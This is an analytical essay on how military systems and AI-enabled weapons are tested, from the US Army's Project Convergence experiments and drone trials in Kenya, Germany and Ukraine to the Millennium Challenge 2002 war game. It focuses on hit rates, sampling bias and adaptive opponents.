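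Testing the links separately would be very efficient if joining them did not change how they behave. If testers tried each of the six links 59 times and saw no failures, they could then claim with 95% confidence that the whole chain is at least 95% reliable. The chance of such a perfect record is p^59, where p is the reliability of the chain, the same as if they had run the whole chain 59 times. But testers have to run the complete chain to find out whether the links behave the same way when joined, and the claim is invalid if they don't.

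### Yuma, 2020

The first experiment brought together 34 technologies. On September 23, 2020, the Army let reporters watch the closing demonstration. C4ISRNET reported that the Army had cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, while Defense One reported a cut from 15 minutes to less than one. Roque's eyewitness report for Janes, *Lessons learned*, describes 20 seconds as a goal the Army seemed to have reached.

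The gain is probably real, since computers exchange data much faster than people retype it, but its size is uncertain. One shell hit a rocket launcher 56 kilometres away. The shell would have had to average about eight times the speed of sound to get there in 20 seconds, so the 20 seconds cannot include its flight.

At least one of the "before" figures includes the rounds' flight time. In CSIS's *Project Convergence*, the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank, Lieutenant General James Richardson said that soldiers at the Army's National Training Center take about 14 minutes on average from seeing a target to landing rounds on it. Those soldiers also faced a live opposing force, while the operators at Yuma followed a planned scenario. Officials have not said how many runs they timed or how many of the fast runs destroyed the target.

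Officials confirmed two misses on the final day. In one, a Gray Eagle drone that was supposed to guide a glide bomb from a second Gray Eagle lost its network connection. In the other, an XM1113 shell from the long-range cannon failed to explode at its target. Defense One reported that several targets were still standing after the shots, so there may have been more misses. Nobody outside the Army can calculate a hit rate without knowing the number of shots.

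General Mike Murray, whose Army Futures Command ran the experiment, said the misses did not really matter, because the Army was testing its ability to see, decide and act first. His reasoning holds for the shell, since a dud is no evidence about how fast the data moved. But the glide bomb's miss did matter, because a failed data link caused it and the purpose of the experiment was to move data.

The public record of earlier testing is thin, but it helps to explain both misses. Brigadier General John Rafferty, who oversaw the Army's new long-range artillery, said the Army had never before fired at targets with an XM1113 shell that carried both high explosive and that guidance kit. Earlier shells had carried an inert filling, so the Army may have checked the shell's accuracy without checking that it would explode, much as the Navy had when it practised with water-filled torpedo heads.

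The network wasn't designed for the job either. Murray said it was meant for a single brigade. Ground radios connected well with one another, and so did aircraft, but linking the ground to the air was hard. Crosswinds prevented flying on many days. Engineers rewrote code throughout the event, and some of the technologies had been laboratory ideas two months earlier.

The organisers had started six weeks earlier with many more technologies than they showed on the final day, and left out those that were not ready. That is a sensible way to develop equipment, but it makes the final day a favourable sample. The Army also had no joint laboratory for connecting the systems before taking them to the desert. Richardson called the need for one his biggest lesson from 2020, and the Army set one up within a year.

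### Mismatched data and crowded networks, 2021

The second experiment involved 110 technologies, seven scenarios and five armed services. *Army assesses wins, challenges as PC21 experimentation comes to a close* (Thompson, 2021), an official account, puts the number of participants at roughly 1,500. It was also better planned as an experiment. Senior officers from the five services spent about six months agreeing on five questions, and more than 300 analysts and data collectors gathered evidence to answer them. Gary Lambert, who led the analysis, compared the Army's earlier network exercises to a petting zoo because companies brought out their equipment with almost no laboratory work beforehand.

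Even with the new laboratory, the teams found many faults in the desert, and most of those they described in public were in the connections between systems. The organisers had expected sharing one map among the services to be an easy start, but it took three weeks, while most scenarios took about one. Some graphics arrived inverted, and a box that was green on the Navy's display could turn red on the Army's, which changed its meaning. Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed the event, estimated that the services ended up about 95% integrated, though he did not say what the percentage measured.

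One cause was that the systems used 24 to 28 different message formats. Translating directly between every pair of 28 formats would take 378 two-way translators, while translating each into one common format takes 28. But a common format isn't enough by itself. Defense One's *What Worked, What Didn't at Army’s Second Connect-Everything Experiment* reports that the Army, Navy and Marines used the same standard messages differently. There was also no standard message for reporting that a shot had destroyed its target, and Magsig warned that targeting software could keep using up ammunition on a target that was already destroyed.

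The network also carried too much routine traffic. On some days, automatic position reports used 96% of its capacity, leaving 4% for everything else. Halving the reports would have left 52%, or 13 times as much. A small test can easily miss this problem. If 240 radios produced that load, the reports from ten radios in a laboratory test would have used only 4% of capacity.

On one day of each five-day scenario, the organisers deliberately degraded the network, for example by cutting satellite links. Richardson admitted that the teams had degraded it themselves on some other days. Magsig said the detailed findings had gone to commanders at secret and top secret level, so the public knows the kinds of fault but not the failure rates.

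### Allies and a new command system, 2022 to 2025

Magsig described the 2021 event as a test of whether the services could connect their technologies at all. For 2022, the organisers planned to connect them on a larger scale, include close allies and work more on degraded networks.

The headline result of Capstone 4, in early 2024, is a summary by Alex Miller, a science adviser to the Army's chief of staff. He said that data now reached weapons crews "two orders of magnitude" faster than at the first Project Convergence, according to Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment*. A hundredfold improvement on 20 seconds would be a fifth of a second. That is plausible for a message between two computers but not for a process in which a person approves a shot, so Miller was presumably measuring something else. He also said that some tasks had gone from minutes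 to seconds, which is what officials had said in 2020.

Miller credited part of the improvement to simpler procedures. Staff avoided classifying information too highly, so they could send it to allies without routing it through a person, and they replaced slides with a shared view of tasks. Such changes may be worth more than a new program and cost less. The Army changed its procedures and technology together, so it is unclear from the speed-up how much the technology contributed.

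At Capstone 5 in March 2025, soldiers at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert tried an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). An armoured battalion, a brigade command post and a corps headquarters used the system. The Army wants it to replace a patchwork of connections with four shared layers: radio and satellite links, computers, a common source of data, and applications such as maps. The U.S. Army's *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence* (2025) calls the trial a "proof of principle", which means showing that a system can work without establishing that it works dependably.

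### Capstone 6, July 2026

The Army then built up to a much harder test. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) lists monthly events with the 4th Infantry Division from August 2025 and a division-wide test, Ivy Mass, in May 2026. After one of the monthly events, the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC), which evaluates equipment independently of its developers, judged the radio and satellite links resilient and effective but noted that the event had not fully stressed them. Ivy Mass added cyber and electromagnetic attacks, but it took place in Colorado, and a battalion from the same division played the enemy.

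Capstone 6 ran from July 20 to 29 at Fort Irwin, where mountains block radio signals and the temperature had reached 106°F shortly before. The division sent more than 8,500 soldiers, and the Army tried out nearly 100 technologies, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn*. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment played the enemy and was free to choose its own tactics. Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026) notes that the regiment fights a visiting brigade every month, so it was far more practised than the battalion in Colorado.

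Borgeson (2026) explains in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that computer-simulated units sent messages over the network so that it carried the traffic of a larger force. This is a good way to test a network when there are too few radios. But the simulation team was still working on its models of degraded networks, so the simulated units tested the network's capacity better than its resistance to attack.

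Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division, told Axios that the shared map of friendly and suspected enemy positions had really worked (*Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). Soldiers also found the location tracking useful. But they reported overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that did not show all the data they needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026).

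Some soldiers kept antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. How evaluators record such interventions matters, as it did in the Navy's case. A log of delivered messages would show that an antenna worked, but only people who were there would know that soldiers had to cool it.

The drones had similar trouble with heat. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett said that the Bolt-M, an attack drone made by Anduril, overheated if it stayed in the air too long. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was speeding up changes to the drone's operating procedures, software and cooling. The water-cooled Perimeter 8, another drone at the exercise, worked day and night, which suggests that better cooling can solve the problem, though it would add weight and expense.

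Anduril advertises a range of more than 12 miles for the Bolt-M, but Bennett had flown it less than half that distance. The drones shared airspace with the division's other aircraft, so soldiers had only short periods to fly and chose to make more flights over shorter distances. Heat and ridges also limited some flights. The short flights therefore don't show whether the drone can fly 12 miles.

Scouts flying another drone, the Neros Archer, sometimes lost contact with it behind ridges that were higher than the ones they were used to in Colorado. They then had to carry its antenna up a hill or to another position, which could reveal where they were. One of the scouts, Specialist Christopher Frank, said they had not crashed at Fort Irwin since they began using that antenna. This is encouraging, but nobody gave the number of flights.

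The Archer was also too heavy to carry with all its equipment. On their first day, the scouts tried to take its case and 11 batteries to an observation post and arrived exhausted. They settled on two batteries, which cut flying time by more than 80%. A buyer who relied on the full kit's endurance would therefore expect over five times as much flying as these soldiers could do. Neros did not respond to DefenseScoop. Anduril said the cases it had sent for its own drone were for moving equipment between sites, and that it sold others better suited to carrying on foot. Teledyne FLIR Defense described its Rogue 1 as the lightest of three drones in an Army programme, at about 30 pounds for a recommended load with two aircraft.

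The drones were still useful. Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair, whose platoon was down to one armoured vehicle, used a drone to knock out passing enemy vehicles without exposing his position. Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected to NGC2, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said that their drones were. Their accounts are therefore evidence about individual drones, not about a chain from sensor to weapon.

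### Operator error or malfunction

The Army kept the vendors out of the training area so that soldiers would have to fight without contractors' help. Richardson had pointed out after the 2021 event that soldiers at war will not have a contractor sitting beside them. The rule also brought the exercise closer to operational testing than the 2020 event, where most participants had been scientists.

But it made failures harder to explain. Corporal Emiliano Lopez said the Rogue 1 took up to 10 minutes to assemble and take down, and described a 30-second delay. Joe Ailinger, a spokesman for Teledyne, called the delay "suspect" and asked what had gone wrong with the user's set-up. He also said the company was given very little time to train the operators. Both accounts could be accurate, since a drone that works well for its makers may work badly for a soldier with little practice.

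If the Army wants to measure how reliable the drone is when briefly trained soldiers use it, operator mistakes count as failures, just as broken motors do. To decide what to fix, the Army also needs to know the cause of each failure, because the remedy might be more training, a clearer display or a new part. If soldiers will get much more practice before they go to war, the exercise may underestimate the drone's reliability. Kass's first requirement, that the unit must be able to use the new capability, applies here.

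Evaluators could learn more while still barring vendors from helping during the battle. The drone could log its video delay, temperature and control inputs, and an observer could note when trouble began. Afterwards, a fully trained operator could fly the same drone with the same settings in similar heat. If the delay came back, the drone or its radio link would be the more likely cause. If it did not, poor training would be more likely, though the test could miss an intermittent fault.

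ATEC did something like this for NGC2, the command system on which it focused its evaluation. It matched soldiers' complaints with digital logs to find out why an application had malfunctioned. Observers also collected soldiers' feedback on the drones, but feedback alone would not settle the dispute about the 30-second delay.

### Buying before the results are public

Army leaders called Capstone 6 a success on the day it ended and said NGC2 was ready to spread to more units. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) says the system sped up targeting but gives no times. It also quotes Ellis's more cautious assessment, "functional but not optimized". In August ATEC said it was still working on its results and had nothing to share, and it does not appear to have published any since.

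Meanwhile, the Army has gone ahead with NGC2. III Armored Corps began receiving the communications and computing layers in September (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October, Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to expand the system, with an initial $162.8 million (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The Army's leaders may well have better evidence than the public, because ATEC shares its findings with them after each experiment, but outsiders cannot check whether that evidence supports the purchases.

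Even a published report might not contain one overall reliability figure, because companies change their software between events and the combined record covers many versions. ATEC also lacks experience with such systems. In AFCEA's *Army Seeks Solutions for Evaluating New Technologies*, ATEC's Christopher Nelson says the command had never evaluated a shared data layer before, and asks industry for better ways to evaluate AI. He argues that asking a language model how it reached an answer merely confirms the biases of the user and the model.

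### Which failures a bench test could have caught

The failures fall into four groups, though some belong to more than one. An overheating drone, for example, has a component that cannot withstand its environment.

| Failure | Kind | Could a bench test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell did not explode (2020) | Component | Partly; it also needed live shots on a range |
| Glide bomb lost its guidance link (2020) | Integration | The effect of a lost link, but not how often links fail |
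| Map symbols changed between services (2021) | Integration | Yes, by connecting the real displays |
| Position reports filled the network (2021) | Integration | Yes, with simulated traffic at full scale |
| Drones and antennas overheated (2026) | Environment | Yes, in a heated chamber |
| Drones lost contact behind ridges (2026) | Environment | The drone's response, but not how often it happens |
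| Eleven batteries were too heavy (2026) | User | No, but a short march would have |
| Rogue 1 video delay (2026) | User or component | Yes, if the equipment caused it |

Heat is the clearest missed opportunity, because it was predictable. At Yuma in 2020, temperatures reached 120°F and aircraft tyres burst on the runway. Before Capstone 6, officials told Breaking Defense that they expected to learn which equipment needed better cooling. A manufacturer can run a drone's motors, radio and camera in a hot chamber, under lamps that imitate the sun, until something fails. If the makers did this, they either used milder conditions or accepted the result.

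The integration failures were harder to foresee because each system could pass its own tests. To find them, engineers needed real systems from several services in one laboratory, and the Army did not have such a laboratory until 2021. Even then, engineers had to think of the right tests, such as sending a Navy symbol to an Army screen or increasing the number of position reports to roughly what a full force would send.

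A bench test cannot reproduce the shock of firing, which might damage a fuze that works on a stand. The Army could still have fired a batch of live XM1113 shells on an ordinary range before including one in a long chain. The battery problem did not require an exercise with thousands of soldiers either, since a few scouts with full packs could have found it on any steep hill.

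## Trials in which weather, jamming or an opponent changed the conditions

Engineers can check beforehand how heat affects a drone's motor, because the effect is much the same in a test chamber as in the Mojave Desert. They have a harder time preparing for changes in what the software sees or receives, such as snow on a tank, a jammed radio link or a soldier who has worked out how to fool a camera. These changes can make a system fail even though it passed every earlier test and nothing in it has broken.

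### Why accuracy falls when the images change

To train an image-recognition model, developers give it thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They hold back some of the pictures to measure its accuracy. The model learns whatever separates one label from another in that collection, which may be the shape of a tank or the shadow that tanks cast on sand. The held-back pictures usually come from the same places and cameras, so a model that relies on shadows still scores well. As in Brunswik's complaint about psychologists, the developers have sampled many pictures but few situations. They would learn more by holding back everything from one country, season or type of sensor.

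Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for finding military objects in aerial and satellite images. Its models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. The software also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

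How often it snows doesn't depend on how well a model copes with snow, so testers can measure its accuracy in snow and weight that result by how often it snows when working out an average. But an opponent who studies the system will look for the conditions in which it does worst. The hypothetical system from earlier averaged about 98% because gales were rare, but an opponent who knows that its success rate drops to 60% in a gale can wait for one before attacking.

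### A missile detector, Maven and a cardboard box

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021).

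The gap is less strange than it sounds. A recognition model typically computes a score for each label and converts the scores into percentages. With two labels, its confidence in the higher-scoring one is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the difference between the scores. A difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Nothing in the formula measures how closely the picture resembles the training pictures, so an unfamiliar picture can still produce a large difference. Developers can adjust the percentages to match the model's actual success rate, but the adjustment is reliable only for the conditions in which they made it.

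Simpson was describing a test of an experimental program, so Military Times overstated the result when it later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy.

Military Times cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts also see less through snow and cloud, so a buyer would need their score on the same bad-weather images to judge how much worse Maven handles those conditions than analysts do. The buyer would also want to know how many of Maven's errors were missed objects and how many were false alarms, because these have very different consequences.

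The third case comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from a DARPA programme called Squad X had built a system to detect people approaching on foot. They put it in the middle of a roundabout and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree, according to the passage quoted in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. The system detected none of the eight. The Marines worked out how to evade it in a day, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

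The story rests on one participant's recollection. A human sentry would presumably have noticed giggling coming from a box. A large sample isn't needed to show the weakness, because a single trick that works every time is enough to defeat the system, however many ordinary walkers it detects.

These cases are old by AI standards, and the public evidence on newer systems is patchy. Lawfare reported that American forces used Maven's software in military operations in the first half of 2026, but no newer accuracy figure seems to be public. Wartime use shows that commanders find the software helpful, but it could be helpful and still make many errors if analysts check its output.

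In a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI programs matched weapons to targets. A program produced a plan in 10 seconds and a person took 16 minutes, but some of the programs' plans ignored important facts, such as weather unsuited to the infrared-guided weapons they proposed (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*). By those times, the program was about 96 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of about 400, which may also reflect the larger number of plans the programs produced. Neither figure counts only the workable plans a commander needs.

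Ukrainian drone makers have responded to the same weakness by keeping people involved. Every company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to an operator, so the hit rates of these drones measure the drone and the operator together.

### Jamming in Ukraine

An enemy can jam the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position, or the radio link that carries video to the operator and commands back. A drone that compares the ground below with stored images can navigate without satellites. One that can follow a target by itself can continue without the radio link in the last part of its flight. A claim that a drone "works under jamming" therefore means little unless the maker says which signals were jammed in the test.

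Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after finding that they lost communication and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. The original report was The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Anduril replied that its drones had hit a significant number of Russian targets. Both statements could be true, since nobody has published the number of attempts or hits.

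Altius also failed in American tests with no enemy present. In one it fell out of control from 2.4 kilometres, and in another it spiralled down and crashed (Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). Jamming may therefore not explain every Altius loss in Ukraine.

Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone, had a better result. Brandon Tseng, the company's president, told GovExec (2024) that it flew within 1,000 metres of jammers in a June 2024 test without being affected. Sceptical NATO and American officials still insisted on a trial against the real enemy. That was reasonable, because Russian operators could change their methods in ways that testers might not have copied. Tseng said the drone then worked at the front, and a Ukrainian operator supported his account. The test seems to have predicted the drone's performance there well.

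### Virtus and HX-2 on the range

The fullest public record covers two German attack drones, Stark's Virtus and Helsing's HX-2. Both loiter over an area and dive into a target once an operator approves it. In October 2025 both companies took part in Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, and in a German army trial near Munster in Lower Saxony.

Stark's Virtus drone missed in all four of its attempts, according to Harici's summary of a Financial Times report. At Munster, one drone missed by more than 150 metres (DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results*, 2025). In Kenya, Stark brought four drones and launched two, and one of their batteries caught fire (Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*). The Kenyan exercise was hard on equipment, with 35°C heat, torrential rain and flying termites. But Helsing's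 drone hit targets in the same exercise, so the weather alone is a poor explanation for Stark's results there.

Stark told Militarnyi that the trials were experimental and that it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya (*Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*). This is hard to reconcile with two launches, unless the company was counting flights that attacked nothing, which are possible because Virtus can return home if it finds no target. According to The Jerusalem Post, Stark also said that it had crashed a hundred times and that this was how it developed its drones. Crashes are useful in developmental testing, but the armies were using these trials to help decide what to buy.

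Accounts of the Helsing HX-2 drone's results conflict. The Jerusalem Post reports 17 hits in Kenya and five in Germany, while Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* reports five in Kenya and 17 in Germany. Jalopnik is probably right, because UNITED24 Media also reports 17 hits from 17 launches at Munster, in Germany, and Molinelli (2025), in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, reports that the British used the drone only 15 times in Kenya.

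That leaves five hits in Kenya. The drone hit a third of the time if all 15 flights were attempted strikes, and every time if only five were. The higher figure would fit the company's claim of hit rates at or near 100% in Germany, Britain and Kenya (Helsing, 2026). In the drone's favour, Scottish infantrymen made all but the first launch, whereas Stark reportedly did not let soldiers fly its drones.

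### HX-2 at the front

The HX-2 did much worse in Ukraine, reaching its target in five of 14 missions (36%), according to German defence ministry information described in Politico's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). Helsing, the drone's maker, replied that there were too few flights to support any conclusion and that lower hit rates are not unusual in combat.

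The company is right that 14 missions are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the drone hit less often in Ukraine than in Munster. Nine of the 31 launches in the two sets missed, all of them in Ukraine. If the drone had been equally likely to hit in both places, the chance of all nine misses falling in Ukraine would be about 1 in 10,000.

| Trial | Drone | Hits / attempts | 95% interval for the hit rate |
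|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, October 2025 | HX-2 | 17 / 17 | 80–100% |
| Kenya and Munster, October 2025 | Virtus | 0 / 4 | 0–60% |
| Ukrainian front, reported February 2026 | HX-2 | 5 / 14 | 13–65% |
| US Army exercise, Lithuania, May 2026 | HX-2 | 15 / 17 | 64–99% |

The intervals treat launches as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. They also show that four launches can establish little. Virtus's record was alarming, but a drone that hits half the time would miss every launch in about one of every 16 four-launch trials.

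The cause of the failures in Ukraine is less certain. Politico reports that most came from technical problems, including unstable video and limits in finding targets, rather than from Russian countermeasures. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the same 36% to Russian jamming. Jamming can make video unstable, so an observer might classify the same failure as a technical problem or as the result of jamming. To tell which it was, engineers would need a record of the radio signals around the drone at the time.

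The 36% may also exclude drones that never took off. Only 25% of HX-2s could launch in front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment, according to a German defence ministry presentation that Bloomberg saw and Kyiv Post summarised. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed the catapult (Militarnyi's *WELT*). Helsing denied that many launches failed, and the ministry said its management had not approved the presentation. If both figures were right and the 14 missions counted only drones that flew, about 9% of the drones that crews tried to launch would have reached a target.

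According to the presentation, the drones for Ukraine also lacked the AI components for guidance and for finding targets. If so, the soldiers at the front were testing a different product from the one tested at Munster, and enemy action does not explain all of the difference in results.

A reporter for DW watched a crew use an HX-2 near Pokrovsk in March 2026 (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*). The soldiers had picked a day with a good forecast. A problem connecting to the ground station delayed the launch. Once the drone was airborne, clouds gathered, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew aborted the mission. On the next mission, in better weather, they hit a truck. A hit rate for the drone would depend on whether the aborted flight counted as a failure. It would also be higher if crews flew only in good weather, although the enemy may keep moving in bad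 weather. The crew's commander said the drone can identify targets but cannot tell whether one has already been destroyed, a problem similar to Maven's trouble with turretless tanks.

The HX-2's later results are better. In a US Army exercise in Lithuania, it had 15 hits and two near misses. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said it could fly under jamming, but also that Helsing's engineers were there "in force" (Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*). After three weeks of trials in Portugal this autumn, Helsing claimed a 100% strike rate, including against moving targets, with satellite navigation fully jammed (Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). The company did not say how many strikes it made, and its claim concerns satellite signals, whereas unstable video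 was among the main problems in Ukraine.

An industry source told Rozouvan that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. Early in 2026, Helsing said that only a low double-digit number of the drones had been used at the front, so nearly all of those missions must have come later. *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (24 Канал, 2026) reports that analysts at Defense Express consider the claims hard to check independently. A count of hits from even a few hundred recent missions would be far better evidence than any result in the table.

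The German armed forces signed contracts with the makers of the Virtus and HX-2 drones in February 2026, after their top general, Carsten Breuer, had cited hit rates above 90% for both. Both drones have since passed tests with live warheads, Virtus in late August and the HX-2 in November (hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026)). The tests checked that the drones hit their targets reliably and that the warheads worked, and the rest of the qualification continues (CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026)). Virtus has improved since its four misses, but the published accounts don't give the number of shots or mention jamming, so a buyer can learn little from them about the problems at the front.

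### When the opponent learns

The reliability formulas assume that a system's failure rate is fixed in stated conditions, so more trials give a better estimate of it. An adaptive opponent undermines that assumption, because the failure rate then depends on what the opponent has learned, partly by watching the system in use.

Suppose that a drone hits 90% of its targets until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and 20% afterwards. Each week the enemy has a 10% chance of finding one. After ten weeks, the chance that the enemy has found nothing is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the expected hit rate is

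0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 20% ≈ 44%

No test in the first week, however large, could have revealed the 44% rate. That figure also predicts any particular week poorly, because the true rate in a given week is either 90% or 20%. Every drone runs the same software, so the countermeasure works against the whole fleet at once, and a commander who loses one drone to it should expect to lose most of the others.

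Testers can answer part of this objection by using a red team, a group that plays the enemy and looks for ways to make the system fail. If the red team finds none in 30 weeks, the T/3 rule from earlier supports a mean time to discovery of at least 10 weeks. An enemy team of equal skill would then have at most an 18% chance of finding one in its first two weeks. With five such teams, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time would be at most 63%.

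That limit holds only if the red team is as capable and well informed as the enemy. The enemy will recover crashed drones and take them apart, so the red team should have one to take apart too. It should also be free to try absurd ideas. The Squad X engineers learned more from a day of Marines trying to fool their system than they could have from weeks of people walking normally, and they could then add crawling figures and moving boxes to the training data. The Marines would no doubt have found another trick, but testers could record whether each new one took longer to find than the last.

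Retesting helps because it replaces old results with recent ones, but a tester can collect only so much evidence before the enemy changes methods. If an army launches 20 drones a week and the jamming changes every two weeks, only about 40 launches describe current conditions. Even if all 40 succeed, they support a hit rate of at least 93%, and the army can never reach the 59 successes needed to claim 95%. The estimate applies only until the enemy's methods change, so a tester should date it.

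Red teams and retests can bound the failure rate for a time, against an enemy of roughly known ability. This is weaker than the usual reliability claim, but it can be enough for a commander planning next week's missions, particularly if the maker fixes faults quickly. Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also performed badly at first on the front. After the company acted on complaints, the drone hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk, according to a sergeant DW interviewed.

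A trial against current jamming is much less useful to an army that wants to store drones for years. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, warned in RUSI's *Europe struggles to stockpile fast-changing drones* (2026) that drones do poorly in Ukraine if their users cannot modify them quickly. Germany plans to equip its brigade in Lithuania with drones from 2027, and they may first be used against an enemy long after their last test. The German contracts include criteria for ending the purchase and clauses that allow for innovation. These would protect the buyer best if they required the makers to update stored drones and retest them every few months against the jamming then in use at the front.

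## How to read the results of an exercise

Officials seldom see the full data from a field exercise. They usually have to judge it from a press release, a few news stories and, sometimes years later, an official report. They can still learn a good deal by asking seven questions in this order:

1. Who ran the exercise?
2. What result would have counted as a failure?
3. How many attempts did the system make?
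4. Who operated it?
5. What could the opponent do, and what did the rules forbid?
6. What did observers record?
7. What did the organisers publish?

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later answers worthless. A hit rate from 50 attempts means little if the maker decided afterwards which attempts to count.

### Organisers and their definition of failure

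A maker wants a sale, and a programme office usually wants its programme to continue. They choose the site, the scenario and the date, and can make each slightly easier for the system, so the results can look too good without anyone lying. It is a warning sign if everyone quoted in a report works for the maker or the programme.

The best safeguard is a numerical pass mark that the organisers publish before the event. Without one, they can call almost anything a success. The analysis plan for Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American war game, defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the idea under test, which covers every outcome except outright rejection. Phrases such as "valuable lessons" and "demonstrated the potential" are a sign of the same problem, because they could also describe a complete failure.

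### Attempts, practice and visitors

A perfect record can come from choosing the best of many systems. Suppose ten drones each make three attempts, and each drone hits half the time. There is a 74% chance that at least one hits all three times. If the organisers publicise only that drone, readers see a perfect record for a drone that misses half the time. The risk is greatest at events with many systems on trial, such as Capstone 6.

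Learning between runs causes a different error. If a system succeeds in four of its first ten runs and nine of the next ten, the overall rate of 65% describes neither period. The later rate is the better guide if engineers fixed a fault, but it is too high if the crew had learned where the targets were. Moving the targets for a few extra runs would help show why the rate rose. If a report gives only the performance "by the end of the exercise", readers can't tell whether the later rate is too high.

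Senior visitors make the results of an exercise less representative of normal performance. A general comes on a fixed day, so the organisers rehearse that day's scenario and show the equipment that worked in rehearsal. Crews also don't want to fail in front of people who control their careers and budgets. If all the figures come from the day of the visit, a reader should ask for the results from the day before.

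The choice of operators can bias results in either direction. Company engineers can work around faults that would stop a soldier, while a barely trained soldier can make a good system look bad. Teledyne suggested as much after the Army kept vendors out of the training area at Capstone 6. A report should give the operators' hours of training and name whoever did the repairs.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

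U.S. Joint Forces Command ran the Millennium Challenge exercise from July 24 to August 15, 2002, to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and coordination would let American forces win quickly. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people, with live forces at nine sites and simulations at 17. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the American side, Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led Red, a Middle Eastern enemy. General William Kernan, who headed the command, promised "free play" and said Red could win. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) is the fullest account that covers both sides.

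Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an invasion, so he struck first. He sent his most sensitive messages by courier so that Blue could not intercept them. Red attacked with missiles from land, ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. It sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

Real troops were waiting to carry out landings in California, so Kernan had the controllers refloat the fleet. They ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. Van Riper described the problems in a secret report, the Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He called the revised losses "re-engineered", because the controllers had worked out how many ships Blue needed to continue. The controllers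 also restricted what Red could do.

| Restriction on Red | Organisers' reason | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No major attacks at night, except in response to Blue | Too few staff to run the game round the clock | Blue never faced continuous pressure |
| No firing at transport aircraft during the landings | The live landings had to fit a 36-hour window | The landings did not test Blue against air defences |
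| Some air-defence radars had to be switched on | Blue had not cleared the way for the landings | Blue could find and destroy them more easily |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the enemy, and no time to wait for contamination to clear | Blue avoided one of Red's main threats |

From July 29, the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's forces, and Van Riper stepped down as commander. Controllers later scripted the surrender of two islands because Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four.

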